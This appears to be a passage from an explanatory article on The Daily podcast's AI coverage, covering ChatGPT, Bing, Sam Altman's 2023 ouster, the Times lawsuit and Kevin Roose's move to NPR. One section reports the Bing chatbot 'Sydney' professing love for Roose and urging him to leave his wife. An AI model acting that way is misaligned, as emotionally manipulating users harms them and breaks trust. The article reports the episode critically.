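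Those departures were awkward for the Times because its leaders had been saying they wanted to make it a video powerhouse. The Daily's success had already prompted one move to the screen, The Weekly, a documentary series that began on FX in June 2019 and later became The New York Times Presents, on which Abrams worked. The newer effort includes short vertical videos for phones, which Kopit Levien discussed in Stratechery's *An Interview with New York Times CEO Meredith Kopit Levien*. Other publishers are also moving towards video, and the Reuters Institute's *The changing shape and new economics of news podcasting* describes a general shift from listening to watching. The Daily still presents itself first as an audio show, and its October 2026 description opens with "This is what the news should sound like."

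## How technology and AI stories came onto the show

The Daily covers AI much as it covers anything else. A Times journalist brings the story, and the host asks whether it is as important as it sounds. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Kevin Roose was at first the journalist who brought these stories. He was a technology columnist who had started the podcast Hard Fork with Casey Newton that autumn.

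### ChatGPT and Bing

Roose discussed ChatGPT on 16 December in a 33-minute episode, *Did Artificial Intelligence Just Get Too Smart?* (2022). The episode description names Roose but not the host. In it, The New York Times called the chatbot "a major breakthrough". ChatGPT could write essays, computer code and television scripts and answer maths questions, and anyone with an internet connection could use it. Almost four years later, Myers (2026) took the episode as his starting point in *A Brief History of Podcasts Talking about A.I.* and called it The Daily's "first demo of ChatGPT".

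Roose returned on 15 February 2023 for *The Online Search Wars*. Microsoft had rebuilt its search engine, Bing, around OpenAI's software and was promoting it as a reinvention of internet search. Bing had long been "kind of a punchline in the tech world", as The New York Times put it, and the episode was meant to examine Microsoft's claim. Barbaro, a former business reporter, remarked that this was a lot of breakthroughs, maybe one too many. He was getting Roose to defend the story, so the remark isn't evidence of what he thought of Bing. Roose had heard the case for the new Bing directly from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, whom Hard Fork had just interviewed.

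That episode was already out of date when listeners heard it. The night before, after going out for a Valentine's Day meal with his wife, Roose had spent two hours typing to the new Bing. The chatbot called itself Sydney and wrote that it wanted to be human, that it loved Roose and that he should leave his wife. He described this on 17 February in *The Online Search Wars Got Scary. Fast.*, where he said that "something is not right" and that he did not think Microsoft had meant to build such a thing into a search engine.

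Roose's conversation with Bing was good evidence that Microsoft had released a product without knowing what it would do in a long exchange. Microsoft had known about some problems, such as occasional inaccuracy, but apparently not this one. One conversation can't show how often Bing behaved like this, and a program that writes "I love you" doesn't necessarily feel anything. The New York Times published the whole transcript, so anyone could check what Roose had typed to get those replies.

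Barbaro's doubts about Microsoft's claim were sensible, but the story changed because Roose kept using the product. Barbaro could press Roose only on what Roose already knew, which didn't yet include the most interesting part. The Times then put that week's episode of Hard Fork on The Daily's feed too. In it, according to The New York Times, Roose and Newton discussed why Bing seemed both more powerful and more unsettling than they had first believed. Daily listeners got three programmes about Bing in a week, all with Roose.

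### Altman's ouster

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Five days later Barbaro interviewed Cade Metz, a Times technology reporter, in *Inside the Coup at OpenAI*.

Metz explained OpenAI's unusual structure, on which much of the story depended. The founders had set it up in 2015 as a non-profit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. It later created a commercial company to raise money, but the non-profit's board kept control and had a duty to the mission, not to investors. The board could dismiss a very successful chief executive without asking Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the company. Metz also described a division between optimists, who wanted to develop the technology and get it to the public, and pessimists, who feared that it could become dangerous.

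Barbaro rightly asked whether the board had defeated its own purpose. Microsoft had offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees were threatening to follow him there. If they had gone, the people who knew how to build the technology would have been working for an ordinary company with no non-profit board above them. The directors might have kept control of OpenAI but lost nearly everything that made that control useful.

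Late on Tuesday night, the board gave in and brought Altman back. The team had already recorded an interview for its episode about his dismissal, so it had to add an ending about his return.

The word "coup" in the title is questionable, because the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and using it was part of their job. Altman arguably behaved like a deposed ruler by setting up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his San Francisco mansion. He told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz about it for their 2026 New Yorker investigation, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Altman remembered telling people there to relax and stopping at six each evening for Negronis, but his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day.

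#### Why the board acted

The split between optimists and pessimists helps explain why OpenAI had such a board and why its directors were nervous. It explains less well why they dismissed Altman. Later evidence points mostly to the reason they gave at the time, that they could not trust what he told them.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had compiled about seventy pages of internal messages to show why Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, should not be running it. He was so afraid of Altman that he sent them as disappearing messages. Farrow and Marantz found an accumulation of smaller allegations, but no single damning item, in this material and in the notes Dario Amodei kept before he left OpenAI in 2020 to found a rival, Anthropic. Altman had allegedly offered the same job to two people, told contradictory stories about who would appear on a live stream,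 and misled colleagues about safety requirements. On a call after the dismissal, the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception. According to people on the call, he replied, "I can't change my personality." Mowshowitz notes that Altman doesn't recall saying this but doesn't deny it.

One of the complaints was that Altman, in many hours of briefing the board, did not mention that Microsoft had released an early ChatGPT in India before finishing a compulsory safety review. A director, Tasha McCauley, learned of it when an employee took her aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Mowshowitz believes that the release was a test of an early version of GPT-4, and that it was how Sydney, the Bing chatbot that alarmed Roose in February, got into the data used to train later systems. If he is right, Sydney was connected to one of the omissions that made the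 board lose trust in Altman.

The directors also discovered that Altman had privately agreed with Brockman and Sutskever to resign if both of them asked him to. All three confirmed the agreement. Brockman called it informal and "purely altruistic", and Altman denied that he had made the promise in exchange for the chief executive's job. Whatever the motive, deciding whether to remove the chief executive was the board's responsibility, and Altman had promised two colleagues a say in it without the board's knowledge.

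Other accounts give similar weight to Altman's conduct. In the podcast episode *OpenAI Part 5*, Huet (2024) retold Altman's ouster and examined his "history of broken promises and alleged manipulation". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an extract from a book by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, who described accusations and shifting alliances inside OpenAI. Discussing his findings on a New York Times podcast, Farrow told Roose and Newton that an "extraordinary preponderance" of people who had dealt with Altman complained that he lied repeatedly.

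Many of these witnesses had quarrelled with Altman, some run competing companies, and others spoke anonymously. Mowshowitz, himself very critical of Altman, thought the New Yorker article was mostly fair but tended to make things look suspicious. An independent inquiry, overseen by Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, two directors who joined after Altman's return, could have helped. But OpenAI never released a report, and people close to the company disagree even about which directors heard the findings. There is therefore very strong evidence that the board distrusted Altman, but the evidence that it was right to do so comes largely from people who had already turned against him.

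The question of Altman's honesty is also tied to the question of safety. Sutskever concluded that Altman's behaviour did not create the conditions for building a safe artificial general intelligence, meaning a system roughly as capable as people across the board. In 2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control such systems. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it got between 1 and 2 per cent, and one researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work. People pessimistic about AI might have been content to leave Altman in charge if they could have relied on such promises.

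The two camps were also less distinct than their names make them sound. Altman wrote in 2015 that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity without any malice, while pursuing some other goal. He used the danger to recruit people to OpenAI, but by 2025 he was writing cheerfully about a "gentle singularity". The word "optimist" describes his later view but doesn't explain why some of his early colleagues felt deceived.

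Metz and Barbaro had none of the New Yorker's evidence, and a programme made in a few days could not have included it. But some of the less ideological story was already available. In the episode notes, The New York Times recommended an article about the board's feuding before the dismissal. According to the article, Altman had confronted a director over a research paper that discussed the company, and the directors had disagreed for months about who should fill the board's empty seats.

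The Times also ran an interview with Altman on The Daily's feed that week, titled *'Hard Fork': An Interview With Sam Altman*. Roose and Newton had interviewed him for Hard Fork two days before the board dismissed him. The interview was a useful record of what he believed about AI before the crisis, but it could not settle whether the directors had been right about him, since neither he nor the hosts knew he would be dismissed.

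The arrangement that Metz described has since changed. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business, leaving the non-profit with a 26 per cent stake. All but one of the non-profit's directors also sit on the company's board.

### The lawsuit and the loss of Roose

On 27 December 2023, five weeks after the Altman episode, the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of infringing its copyright by using millions of its articles to train their systems. The ChatGPT, Bing and Altman episodes came before the suit, so their hosts had no lawsuit to disclose. But the Times said in its complaint that it had raised the matter with both companies in April 2023, so it was already in a dispute with OpenAI when Barbaro and Metz discussed the company's future that November.

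There is no sign that the lawsuit affected the interview, and a newspaper can't reasonably stop covering an industry because it is suing part of it. Listeners should still be told about the suit because they can't allow for a connection they don't know about, which is the same reason public radio stations gave over Caliphate. On Hard Fork, Roose and Newton regularly mentioned the suit when they talked about OpenAI or Microsoft.

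By 2026, The Daily's AI stories had moved beyond focusing mainly on what new chatbots could do. In March, *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon* covered the failed talks between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Sheera Frenkel, who reports on how technology affects people's lives, explained what the dispute revealed about the future of warfare. According to The New York Times, war in the Middle East had made it increasingly clear how much the American military relied on AI. The episode description also pointed listeners to a guide to the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI, which the Times was suing. Three hosts now share the programme, so Barbaro no longer automatically gets the big AI stories. That month he also discussed the Oscar nominees with the film critic Manohla Dargis on The Sunday Daily.

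Barbaro seems never to have said publicly what he thinks about AI. His doubts about Bing and his question about OpenAI's board came in interviews where his job was to test the guest's account, and he might have raised both whatever he believed.

Roose, who does give his opinions, has left. In September 2026 he and Newton announced a new show, Machine Gods, with NPR, the public radio network. Podnews' *A new home for Kevin Roose and Casey Newton* (2026) described it as the first deal under NPR's new chief content officer, Nadine Zylstra. The show was to start in October and come out twice a week in audio and video. In a statement quoted in Roush's *New show from tech reporters heads to NPR* (2026), Roose called AI "the biggest story of our lifetimes" and complained that most coverage of it was "either cheerleading or doomsaying".

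The Times still has reporters who can explain AI, as Metz and Frenkel did. Roose will be harder to replace, because as a columnist he could give his opinion of a product as well as report what had happened, and he was used to speaking into a microphone. In November he discussed the year in AI with David Remnick on The New Yorker Radio Hour, in *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*. By then he had also published The AGI Chronicles, a book on the race to build superintelligence. Korach reported the same month that the Times had tried to bring back one of its departed stars, but the opening of her article doesn't name the person. NPR plans to offer Machine Gods to its member stations in early 2027, so Roose may soon be on some of the same public radio stations as The Daily.
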